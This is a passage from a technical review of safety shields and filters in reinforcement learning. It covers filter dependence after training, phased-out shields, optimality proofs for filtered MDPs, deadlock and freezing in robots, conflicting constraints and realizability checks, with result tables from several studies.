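| Training | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
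| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as well once the filter was removed, but they broke the safety limits at about two-thirds of their steps. Agents that received a penalty rarely broke the limits, whether or not they had trained with a filter. Agents that recorded the executed action never docked, and they had few violations only because their episodes lasted about 18 steps.

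The results varied considerably with the type of filter. With a filter that simulates the fallback controller instead of consulting a predefined set, agents trained without a penalty docked 92% of the time when the filter was on and 34% when it was off. A penalty narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the same filter and a penalty did equally well with the filter on or off. Within a single setting, some random seeds produced agents that depended on the filter and others did not.

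Across all the experiments, penalising violations and training without a filter most reliably produced agents that could do without one. When training itself had to be safe, penalising the filter's interventions worked best. Agents also learned better with filters that switch at the last moment than with filters that make the smallest correction, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the wider range of situations the agents could explore. The comparison between PPO and SAC is less useful, because the docking rewards had been tuned for PPO and hardly any SAC agents learned to dock.

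Könighofer and colleagues studied the same question with a two-player version of the video game Snake. Their shield calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing while the snake is still moving towards it. The shield prevented every collision while a simple learning agent was training. The trained agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, compared with 54 for an agent that trained and played without one.

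The researchers then trained deep neural networks to compare two kinds of shield. An uninformed shield blocks moves without giving the agent feedback about them. An informed shield also gives the agent a negative reward for every blocked move, even those the agent did not propose. In one experiment this reward was −100, the same as for losing the game. Shielded agents did better during training in every case, but in most experiments their final policies behaved less safely than those of agents trained without a shield.

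The uninformed agents failed because nothing distinguished a blocked move from a harmless one. But the informed agents mostly failed too, so a penalty does not reliably prevent the problem. This may be because the shield kept them out of dangerous positions, so they learned that certain moves were bad but never practiced recovering from a mistake.

### Phasing the shield out

Removing the shield gradually gives the agent some of that practice. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six small grid environments where the agent can't see its own exact position or that of its opponents. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and masks any action that would be unsafe in at least one of them.

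Masking leaves a blocked action's score in the network largely unchanged. In the truck example, suppose training raises the masked probability of turning left from 75% to 90%. If each action has its own adjustable score, the updates raise the score for turning left, lower the score for waiting and don't change the score for driving straight on. With the shield off, the probability that the truck drives straight on is 51%, down from 60% before training.

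Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows average violations per environment, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
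| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

The agents trained with the phased-out shield seldom broke the rules, even after it was removed. They had few violations during training partly because the shield was still protecting them for some of that time. The comparison used small environments and a single basic learning algorithm, so the same schedule might work less well for a robot. Phasing out a shield also means accepting some violations, and Carr and colleagues recommend it when a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

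The shield also helped the agents find rewards. In a maze of traps, an agent choosing actions at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had a success to learn from.

### When a permanent filter costs no reward

More recent work keeps the filter on after training, which changes the question from whether the agent can do without it to whether it lowers the best reward the agent can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$, the agent learns in a new MDP with these probabilities and rewards:

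$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

In this filtered MDP, storing the proposed action with the outcome of its replacement is correct, because that really is what happens when the agent proposes it. The theorem has these main conditions:

- **The filter is perfect.** It always keeps the agent in the largest set of states from which safety is achievable, and it never changes an action that would do so anyway.
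- **Every episode starts inside that set.**
- **Nothing changes over time.** The environment, the rewards and the filter stay fixed, and the rewards are bounded.

Under these conditions, the agent never violates the constraint during training. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in an ordinary MDP of this kind also converges in the filtered MDP. An optimal policy for the filtered MDP, when run behind the same filter, achieves the same return as the best policy that satisfies the hard constraint.

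The last result holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one. The first property means the agent can earn at least as much reward in the filtered MDP as the best safe policy earns, and the second means it can't earn more.

A penalty for interventions encourages the agent to propose safe actions. If the filter is perfect, the penalty leaves the best achievable reward unchanged, because an agent that proposes an unsafe action could instead propose the replacement, receive the same reward and avoid the penalty. An imperfect filter may alter even its own replacement when the agent proposes it, and the penalty can then lower the best achievable reward.

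Most of the shields described so far fail at least one condition. SQRL and Recovery RL keep updating their critics, so their filters change during training. A shield that permits some risk does not enforce a hard constraint. An overcautious shield blocks safe actions, as AdvEx-RL's does in the four-cell corridor. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long learning takes, and an agent that accepted some risk might earn more reward than the best safe policy.

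Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drives to a goal between four pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. They compared a filter that thresholds a learned safety value with one that simulates the fallback policy, as the pendulum shield does. The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. This is because it accepts an action only if the car could stop safely afterwards, and a stationary car stays safe in these tasks. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter.

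Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as those without one. On the circle task, agents with the simulating filter learned faster and earned clearly more, probably because without it, high speed near a wall often leads to crashes. Neither learned filter is provably perfect in the theorem's sense, and the researchers did not compute the best possible safe reward. The experiment shows that a good approximate filter can work without reducing reward in two simple tasks, but it does not test the theorem's exact claim.

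### Competitive robots trained behind filters

*Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, extends the theorem to two players whose interests are directly opposed. Suppose both players have perfect filters. If neither can do better in the filtered game by changing only its own policy, then neither can do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The proof applies only when both players keep to safe actions, so it does not cover an opponent that may choose to crash.

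In the main test, two simulated Go2 robots play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each tries to reach the other's end first, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained the task policies with the finished filter in place, using earlier versions of the policies as some of the opponents. The policies received no information about the filter and no penalty when it intervened.

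They compared this approach with four methods that train without a filter. They also gave those four the same filter after training. In the table, arrows show the change when a method gets the filter. The second game has one robot attacking and the other defending:

| Training method | Touchdown: wins | Touchdown: safe games | Attack–defence: wins | Attack–defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
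| Behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |

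Adding the filter afterwards made most policies safer but hardly improved their play in the touchdown game, and in the attack–defence game it lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 percentage points. According to the paper, policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often interrupted them. Policies trained behind it learned tactics that seldom triggered it. A policy can therefore also do badly because it has never trained with the filter, which is the reverse of the dependence that worried researchers in 2022.

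About one game in ten still included a violation by the robot trained behind the filter. The opponents also included robots without filters, a case the theorem does not cover. The strongest of them won only 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the new method, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. However, none of these opponents had trained specifically to beat the new method.

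The researchers also ran the attack–defence game on a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained behind the filter succeeded in seven attacks and seven defences, and eight attacks and nine defences were free of violations. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences, with six attacks and eight defences free of violations. The person reached higher speeds against the filtered robot, so its lead probably wasn't due to an easier opponent, but differences of one or two trials in ten could be chance.

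## When the shield stops the agent from moving

A shield that blocked every move would keep a truck safe but make it useless. Milder forms of this problem are common. In a deadlock, the agent stays safe but stands still or cycles without making progress. A shield can also keep the agent out of part of the environment, or restrict training so much that the agent never learns its task. The violation count is low in all these cases, so an operator has to use other records to detect them.

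### What each failure looks like in the logs

A useful log records the agent's position, the proposed and executed actions, the risk score and the policy in control at every step. The failures then leave different traces:

| Failure | Position | Interventions | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Stops changing short of the goal | The shield blocks the same move at every step | The task policy still proposes to move |
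| Cycling | Returns to the same few places | Control alternates between task and fallback policy | The distance to the goal falls and rises by the same amount |
| Closed-off region | Changes freely but never crosses a certain line | Blocked moves cluster along that line | In a simulator, the agent crosses safely without the shield |
| Lost exploration | Covers few places during training | Frequent from early in training | Reward stays low, and the agent also fails with the shield off |

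If the agent stands still when the shield isn't intervening, the task policy is the cause. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage an agent to freeze.

A detector that checks only speed misses an agent that is stuck but still moving. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2025) defines two separate failures for robots. At an undesirable equilibrium, the robot stops somewhere other than its target. In dysfunctional circulation, it moves forever but stays within a small distance of an obstacle. Logs are finite, so a practical detector needs a time limit. For example, it could raise an alarm when 200 steps pass without the agent getting closer to its goal than it had been before. A shorter limit gives earlier warnings but also flags trucks that are only waiting for others to pass or taking a necessary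 detour.

### A corridor closed by a cautious estimator

AdvEx-RL's score depends on how soon an adversary could crash the truck, so it is high near any wall, even where the truck could easily steer away. If the truck is $d$ cells from the nearer wall when it moves forward, the adversary needs $d$ more moves to hit the wall. With a discount factor of 0.8, the forward move scores $0.8^{d+1}$. The score is 0.41 at three cells and 0.33 at four, so a shield with a threshold of 0.40 blocks any forward move made three cells or fewer from a wall.

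The truck can't get through a corridor six cells wide, because the lanes are 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 cells from the nearer wall. In a corridor seven cells wide, it can use only the middle lane, which is four cells from both walls.

Raising the threshold reopens the six-cell corridor, but the same threshold also applies everywhere else. The last column of this table returns to the icy yard, where the truck's next move may crash it at once and the nearest crash is otherwise ten steps away:

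| Threshold | Open lanes, six cells wide | Open lanes, seven cells wide | Highest chance of an immediate crash allowed in the icy yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 1 | 42% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 49% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 7 | 86% |

In the corridor, the higher threshold does no harm as long as every move works as intended. In the yard, it lets through moves that are more and more likely to end in a crash. Even 0.40 is too high for the yard, so no single threshold suits both places.

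Changing the continuation policy deals with the cause. If the estimator assumes the best possible fallback after each move, forward moves in the corridor have no risk and every lane opens. But if the truck slides one cell towards the nearer wall on 2% of moves, a forward move beside the wall has a 2% risk. One lane further in, the truck crashes only if it slides twice in a row, so the risk is about 0.04%. A threshold of 1% would close the two outer lanes and leave four open.

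The safety drawback is that the shield now depends on its fallback policy. The 0.04% risk estimate is correct only if the fallback steers away after the first slide. If a badly trained fallback drives into the wall half the time, the true risk is about 1%, or 25 times the estimate. The estimator could instead predict the risk when the task policy stays in control. The shield would then let a careful task policy use the corridor, but each new task policy would need a new estimator.

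### The switching cycle

Rahman and colleagues explain that using separate task and fallback policies can also cause deadlock. After the fallback policy moves the agent to a safer state, the task policy regains control. But a weakness in the task policy or an outside disturbance may lead the agent back to the same dangerous state, where the shield intervenes again.

A truck whose goal lies beyond the six-cell corridor could get stuck at the entrance, with the task policy repeatedly driving it up to the corridor and the fallback policy backing it away. If both policies always make the same choice in the same state and nothing else changes, the cycle never ends.

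An agent can get stuck even when both policies are good. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), an office robot has to serve coffee at one end of a row of rooms and also visit the other end. One policy takes the shortest path left and another takes the shortest path right. If they take turns, the robot can move back and forth between the two middle rooms forever, although either policy alone would reach its goal. Choosing the policy at random at each step breaks this cycle, because sooner or later one policy gets several turns in a row. A shield can't hand over control at random, though, because the task policy might then make a dangerous move. For safety rules, Avni and colleagues have the policies share their lists of safe actions at each step, and the policy in control picks an action that is on all of them.

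### What AdvEx-RL's deadlock test covered

Rahman and colleagues searched for deadlock cycles in AdvEx-RL and its baselines in their three navigation environments, using their adversarial attack at rates from 0% to 100%. They found none for any method across 100,000 test episodes, using a detector with a 20-step look-ahead.

The number of episodes is large enough to show that short cycles are rare under these conditions. If the conditions had been identical throughout, the true rate would probably be below 0.003%. But a 20-step look-ahead could miss a truck that drives 15 steps into an aisle and 15 steps back out. A search for cycles also doesn't show whether the shield has blocked a useful route.

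The result is weak evidence about other tasks. Recovery RL also switches between two policies, and it had no cycles either, so these environments may rarely cause deadlock with any method. Deadlock could be more common in a warehouse with narrow aisles, oncoming trucks or deliveries that require repeated trips. The attack was also designed to cause violations. An attacker that wanted to stop the agent from working would instead try to keep it near the threshold, where the shield intervenes most often.

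### When a halted robot is acceptable

Rahman and colleagues argue that deadlock can sometimes be useful. It is better for an expensive robot to stay in a safe place until human operators rescue it than to crash. People may also prefer a cautious robot. *Look Further* (2026), a paper on robots in residential buildings, cites a user study in which people rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour, and fast passing as the least polite and least trusted.

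The argument holds only if the robot is safe where it stops, someone will notice, and waiting does little harm. A truck that halts in the cold store will break down, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A hovering drone will run out of battery, and a delivery robot standing in a fire exit endangers other people. A legged robot can't stop in the middle of a jump.

If the designer can foresee a case where stopping is unsafe, the safety rule should include it, as the cold-store rule does. A shield that treats zero speed as safe everywhere would let a vehicle stop on a level crossing as it would in a parking bay.

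### Why barrier filters stop short of the goal

The small corrections of a control barrier function filter can reduce the agent's speed to zero. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive where it happens. For a truck that directly controls its velocity, their condition for a stopping point away from the goal becomes:

$$h(s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{task}}(s)=\delta\,\nabla h(s)\ \text{ for some }\delta<0$$

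The truck is at the edge of the safe set, and the task policy outputs a velocity pointing straight at the obstacle. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points towards the obstacle. Here that is the entire velocity, so the truck stops.

Suppose a round pillar stands between the truck and its goal. The truck stops only if it is exactly in line with the goal and the centre of the pillar. Anywhere else on the pillar's edge, its remaining velocity carries it around. A long flat wall traps the truck from a wide range of starting positions, because a truck that reaches the wall slides towards the point opposite the goal and stops there. Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that in two dimensions a bounded obstacle always creates an odd number of stopping points, of which just over half are unstable. The pillar's only stopping point is unstable. The wall, if its ends are rounded, has a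 stable one in the middle and an unstable one at each end.

They also prove that these stopping points don't depend on the choice of barrier function or on $\kappa$, the setting that controls how early the filter slows the truck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes an earlier method that adjusts $\kappa$ while the robot is running, using neural networks to predict how long a deadlock would last. Under the conditions of the proof, such a method can't remove a stopping point, but it might change the robot's path to avoid one.

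Robots working near each other can become obstacles to one another. In a collision-avoidance experiment with several vehicles, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlock with every barrier-function method tested. Its detector flags a deadlock when two vehicles have kept similar headings for 100 consecutive steps, or one second. A separate controller then steers them apart for another 100 steps, still subject to the safety filter. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock more strictly, requiring that every robot have zero velocity and a zero control command and that none have cleared the area of conflict. This definition would miss a group in which one robot is still moving and the others are stuck.

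### Robots that freeze among people

Researchers who study crowd navigation call a similar failure the freezing robot problem. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, explains that safety-first planners enlarge the zone around each pedestrian. These zones can block every path in the planner's map even though the robot could get through, much as in the six-cell corridor.

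Zhang and colleagues measured freezing as the share of time steps when the robot's speed was below a low limit. They compared two methods in a simulated 3 by 3 metre area with 11 to 21 pedestrians, running 500 episodes for each method at each density. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) calculates which velocities avoid a collision if everyone does their share of the avoiding. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity, and the robot tends to stop. Their own method is a reinforcement-learning policy with a reward for keeping its distance. They scale this reward down in dense crowds so that it doesn't outweigh progress.

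| Pedestrians | Reached goal without collision, ORCA | Reached goal without collision, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 15 | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| 19 | 83.6% | 93.6% |
| 21 | 74.8% | 86.4% |

ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew, while the learned policy froze in less than 1% of time steps at every crowd density. The learned policy reached its goal in over 98% of episodes, but with 21 pedestrians it collided with someone on the way in more than 10% of episodes. The freezing rate includes sensible waiting, so the best rate isn't necessarily zero.

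Another approach is to treat people as guides as well as obstacles. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) follows groups moving in a suitable direction, and the paper reports significantly less freezing in dense crowds.

### Exploration lost to shielding

During training, an overcautious shield can keep the agent from discovering how to do its task. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, measured this with a shield that learns its model while the agent trains. The shield merges situations that have behaved alike so far and blocks actions that resemble earlier mistakes. It can therefore prevent some mistakes the agent has not yet made, but it can also block a harmless action that it wrongly matches to a mistake.

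They tested seven tasks and trained 30 agents per method on each. These are the averages for four of the tasks:

| Task | Reward without → with shield | Safe test episodes without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | 0.37 → 0.07 | 80% → 73% |
| Walking along a pavement | 0.93 → 0.67 | 93% → 89% |
| Taxi | −147.6 → −92.9 | 57% → 100% |
| Car racing | 376 → 622 | 100% → 100% |

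The shield reduced unsafe training episodes in all seven tasks and improved the final reward in five. On the grid, it reduced unsafe episodes by only about 20%, and the final policy had a lower reward and was less safe. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration there by generalising too far.

Their method includes two safeguards against this. The program merges two situations only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and outcomes, and the shield allows any action it has no evidence against. The second safeguard lets the agent gather evidence about untried actions, as did the random actions that Brorholt and colleagues allowed. But it also means the agent may have to make a new kind of mistake once before the shield can block it.

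### Separate thresholds and fallbacks that make progress

AdvEx-RL uses the same threshold to take control from the task policy and to hand it back. A lower threshold for handing back prevents rapid switching. Suppose a truck drives straight at a wall and the fallback policy takes over four cells away, when the score exceeds 0.40. With a single threshold, the task policy regains control after one step back, so the cycle repeats every two steps. If the score has to drop below 0.20 first, the fallback policy backs the truck up until it is eight cells from the wall, and the cycle repeats every eight steps.

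The truck still cycles, but the fallback policy now returns control in a more open place, where a task policy with some randomness is more likely to take another route. The lower threshold can also leave the fallback policy in control permanently. A forward move scores below 0.20 only if the truck is at least seven cells from both walls, so in an aisle less than 13 cells wide, a task policy that keeps proposing to drive along the aisle would never regain control. Running the fallback policy for a fixed minimum time, like the 100 steps in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, avoids this problem.

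A fallback policy that also makes progress addresses the cause of the stopping more directly. Xue and Figueroa add a constraint to the barrier filter that guides the robot along the edge of an obstacle when it would otherwise stop. Going around an obstacle may require moving away from the goal for a while, so a rule that the robot must always get closer to its goal wouldn't work. They prove that the robot converges to its goal under their assumptions, which include enough information about nearby obstacles. The method treats the robot as a point with a safety margin around it and excludes very tight passages, so it wouldn't get the robot through a corridor that the margin has closed.

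Such a fallback needs information about the goal, so it would lose some of the flexibility of AdvEx-RL's fallback policy, which works with any task.

### STARs: a shield that enforces progress

A designer can also make progress part of the shield's specification. "The truck visits the delivery bay again and again" is a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must eventually happen. In temporal logic it is $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,b$, where $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step" and $b$ means "the truck is at the bay". Blocking moves isn't enough to enforce this requirement, because a truck that can always return to the bay may never do so.

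Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs). Before the agent runs, a program analyses a graph of the environment's states and possible moves. It doesn't need the probabilities or the rewards. The program turns the specification into a strategy template, which contains three kinds of local rule:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action, such as a move after which it could never reach the bay again.
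- It may take a "co-live" action only a limited number of times. If the specification says that a truck must eventually stay in its parking bay for good, for example, leaving the parking bay is co-live.
- A "live group" is a set of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps visiting states where such actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

At runtime, the shield adjusts the probabilities that the task policy gives to its actions. If $\mu(a)$ is the original probability of action $a$, its new weight is:

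$$w(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\eta\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}\\ \mu(a)+\eta\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the co-live action, and $n_H$ is the number of visits to states where the live group was available since the agent last took an action from that group. The enforcement parameter $\eta$, which the paper writes as $\gamma$, sets how quickly the shield increases the pressure. The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small cut-off $\theta$ and rescales again.

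Suppose a truck earns most of its reward in one part of the warehouse. Each time it passes the turning to the delivery bay, its task policy takes the turning with a probability of 10%. With a cut-off of 5%, the shield changes this probability as follows:

| Times the truck has passed the turning | $\eta=0.01$ | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 18% | 55% |
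| 5 | 14% | 40% | 85% |
| 20 | 25% | 70% | 100% |

The truck becomes more likely to turn with each missed turning, until the cut-off makes turning certain. The probability of driving past falls to 5% after 17 missed turnings at $\eta=1$, 170 at $\eta=0.1$ or 1,700 at $\eta=0.01$, and the shield then removes that option. Once the truck has turned, the counter returns to zero and the task policy is unrestricted again.

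Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded agent meets the specification from every state where this is possible, if the graph is correct and the task policy gives every action some probability. If the agent can keep moving between the rewarding places and the required ones, small enough values of $\eta$ and $\theta$ also keep its average reward as close as desired to the original policy's. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an operator who needs a delivery every hour has to choose settings that make the agent deliver that often. The operator can change $\eta$ while the agent is running. An earlier version of *Follow the STARs* (2025) suggests raising it when a robot with a nearly empty battery has to reach a charging station.

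The researchers tested this trade-off on 383 random grids, where a robot had to keep visiting one region but earned its rewards in another. Raising $\eta$ increased visits but lowered reward, and reward fell more steeply when the regions were far apart. Adding random noise to the policy instead gave far fewer visits for a similar reward. In a cooking game with two agents, the program computed shields for models with up to 2.2 million states in about an hour.

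The third test used a simulated moon lander with eight state variables, too complex for an exact graph. The researchers replaced it with a 60 by 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. They had trained the task policy to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to bring it down on a randomly placed pad. Each method had 200 attempts:

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
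|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety-only shield was meant to keep the lander from leaving the area or landing away from the pad, but it didn't guide the lander to the pad. STARs did, even with a crude model. Because the model was wrong about how the lander moves, the proof doesn't apply here, and the 87% figure depends on a well-chosen $\eta$. The low figure without a shield is unsurprising because the task policy had never learned to aim for the pad.

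STARs can't open a route that the safety rules block, but its analysis can show the problem before the agent runs. If the designer marks every forward move in the six-cell corridor as unsafe and the delivery bay is at the far end, the program will show that the truck can't meet the specification from the near side. No setting of $\eta$ will get the truck through, so the designer has to change the safety rule or the estimator.

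## When every available action breaks a constraint

A deadlocked agent is usually safe where it is. But an agent can also reach a state where every action, including stopping, breaks a constraint, so it can only choose which constraint to break.

Suppose a robot carries a fragile load towards an obstacle at 2 m/s. It can brake at up to 3 m/s², but braking harder than 1 m/s² breaks the load. A robot moving at speed $v$ with braking $b$ stops after $v^2/(2b)$, so this one needs 2 metres to stop without damage. If the shield intervenes 1.5 metres from the obstacle, the robot can either brake at 1 m/s² and hit the obstacle at 1 m/s, or brake at about 1.33 m/s², stop just in time and break the load.

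| Distance when braking starts | Braking needed to stop in time | Impact speed if the robot protects the load |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s² | no impact |
| 2 m | 1 m/s² | no impact |
| 1.5 m | 1.33 m/s² | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 4 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver | 1.7 m/s |

The shield would have avoided the choice by intervening at 2 metres or earlier. In practice it needs a little more room, because a robot that checks its actions every 0.1 seconds travels 0.2 metres between checks.

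### Late interventions, conflicts and one-sided fallbacks

A shield can intervene too late because its threshold is too high, because discounting hides distant failures or because it overestimates how hard the robot can brake. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, measured the effect of overestimated braking in a simulated warehouse where drones and ground robots work among people who ignore them. Each robot has a control barrier function filter, and a program derives the filter's constraints from a catalogue of robot types, loads and safety rules. In 91 test encounters, a heavy drone had to get past a person walking straight at it. When the filter used a standard drone's braking figure and was set to intervene late, the heavy drone came too close in 48% of encounters. With the correct figure, it never came too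 close at any setting. Setting the filter to intervene early prevented violations even with the wrong figure, which hid the error.

A constraint can also take effect when it is already too late to obey it. In the same warehouse, a robot must stay 2 metres from people when it carries a hazardous load, but only 0.8 metres when it carries an ordinary one. A robot that picks up a hazardous load 1.5 metres from someone therefore breaks the rule immediately. In tests with unfamiliar combinations of robots and loads, 217 pickups began inside a forbidden distance. When the program delayed each pickup until there was enough room, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 96% to 40%.

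Two constraints conflict when the agent could satisfy either one but not both. The robot at 1.5 metres would pass a collision check, because full braking stops it in 0.67 metres, and a load check, because it could brake gently. Neither check would detect the conflict, but a single check that calculates the stopping distance under gentle braking at 1 m/s² would detect it in time.

Sometimes an acceptable action exists but the fallback policy doesn't take it. A fallback trained only to avoid collisions might brake at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is 2.5 metres away, although 0.8 m/s² would be enough. It would satisfy the collision constraint but violate the one on the load, which its training left out. Intervening earlier doesn't help, because this fallback would break the load from any distance. The designer has to include the load in its training, for example by using the smaller of two safety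 margins, one for the obstacle and one for the load.

To find the cause of a violation, a designer can replay it in a simulator from the moment the shield intervened. If some sequence of actions satisfies every constraint from there, the fallback policy is at fault. If none does, the designer can move the starting point back a few steps at a time until the robot can satisfy every constraint. The distance back to that point shows how much sooner the shield should have acted. If there is no such point, either the constraints cannot all be met together or something happened that the model left out, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

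### Stuck states

A stuck state is not yet a violation, but the shield finds no action acceptable. Absolute thresholds can cause stuck states, while relative ones can't. In return, Scarbro and colleagues prove that an absolute threshold $\lambda$ limits the risk of a whole run. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most:

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}$$

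The proof says nothing about what happens after the agent gets stuck.

A short horizon can lead an agent into a stuck state. Suppose a shield looks five steps ahead and approves a move that makes a collision unavoidable in seven. Two steps later, the collision is within the horizon and every action fails the check. Scarbro and colleagues show that in some environments, the actions such a shield allows are certain to end in a stuck state. Looking further ahead or changing the threshold can remove the problem, and in one of their examples either change was enough. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevents stuck states through its minimum risk budget for each next state.

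Uncertain perception can also leave a shield with no allowed action. In Scarbro and colleagues' taxiway study, the shield rejects any action that is disallowed in at least one possible state. If the aircraft could be near either edge of the taxiway, a left turn may be disallowed in one possible state and a right turn in another. With perfect perception, every state had at least one allowed action. Raising the coverage of the sets of possible states from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but stuck states more common, because fewer actions are allowed in every state of a larger set. Compared with an aircraft whose shield treated the camera-based estimate as exact, the aircraft using these sets sometimes completed more runs at 95% coverage but often completed fewer at the higher settings.

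Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky. The agent could then take another camera reading, halt or call a human operator. Before deployment, designers can also calculate how often the agent would get stuck, and revise the shield if the figure is too high.

### Proving that an acceptable action always exists

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are realizable, meaning that they never leave the agent without an acceptable action, but the method needs a finite list of states and actions. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check realizability for continuous positions, speeds and steering angles. Their condition is:

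$$\forall o\;\forall h\;\exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h)$$

For every observation $o$ and every memory $h$ that the shield may hold, some action $a$ must satisfy the safety rules $\varphi$. Checking this is like a game in which an opponent picks $o$ and $h$, and the shield must always be able to respond with an action that satisfies $\varphi$.

The designer supplies the rules, the possible range of each sensor reading and a description of how the robot moves. If the check fails, the designer changes one of these and reruns the check. For the robot with the fragile load, the rule "never touch the obstacle and never brake above 1 m/s²" fails on its own, because the opponent can pick a speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 1.5 metres. Adding the rule $v^2\le 2x$, where $x$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres, excludes that state. If the robot starts in a state that obeys the new rule,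 it can keep obeying the rule by braking at 1 m/s² until it stops.

Rules that refer to earlier values are harder to check because they can require unlimited memory, and the check may then never finish. Kim and colleagues prove that the check always finishes if the current state and action fully determine the next values of the variables in the rule. The designer can then rewrite the rule so that it refers to the next step instead of the previous one. "Do not return to this area for 20 steps" meets this condition if the robot's movements are predictable and the map has a finite number of areas.

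They used such a rule to stop a wheeled robot from going back and forth. The shield remembers the robot's recent positions and actions, sorts them into a grid, and forbids the robot to repeat an action in the same place. If the grid has few action cells and the memory is long, the robot can run out of actions it hasn't tried. Kim and colleagues counted how often this happened in 500 episodes for each setting:

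| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The shield with 100 remembered steps and 30 action cells never ran out of actions in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it could. The true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. However, the check covers every combination of observation and memory within the designer's ranges, which may include some that the robot would never encounter.

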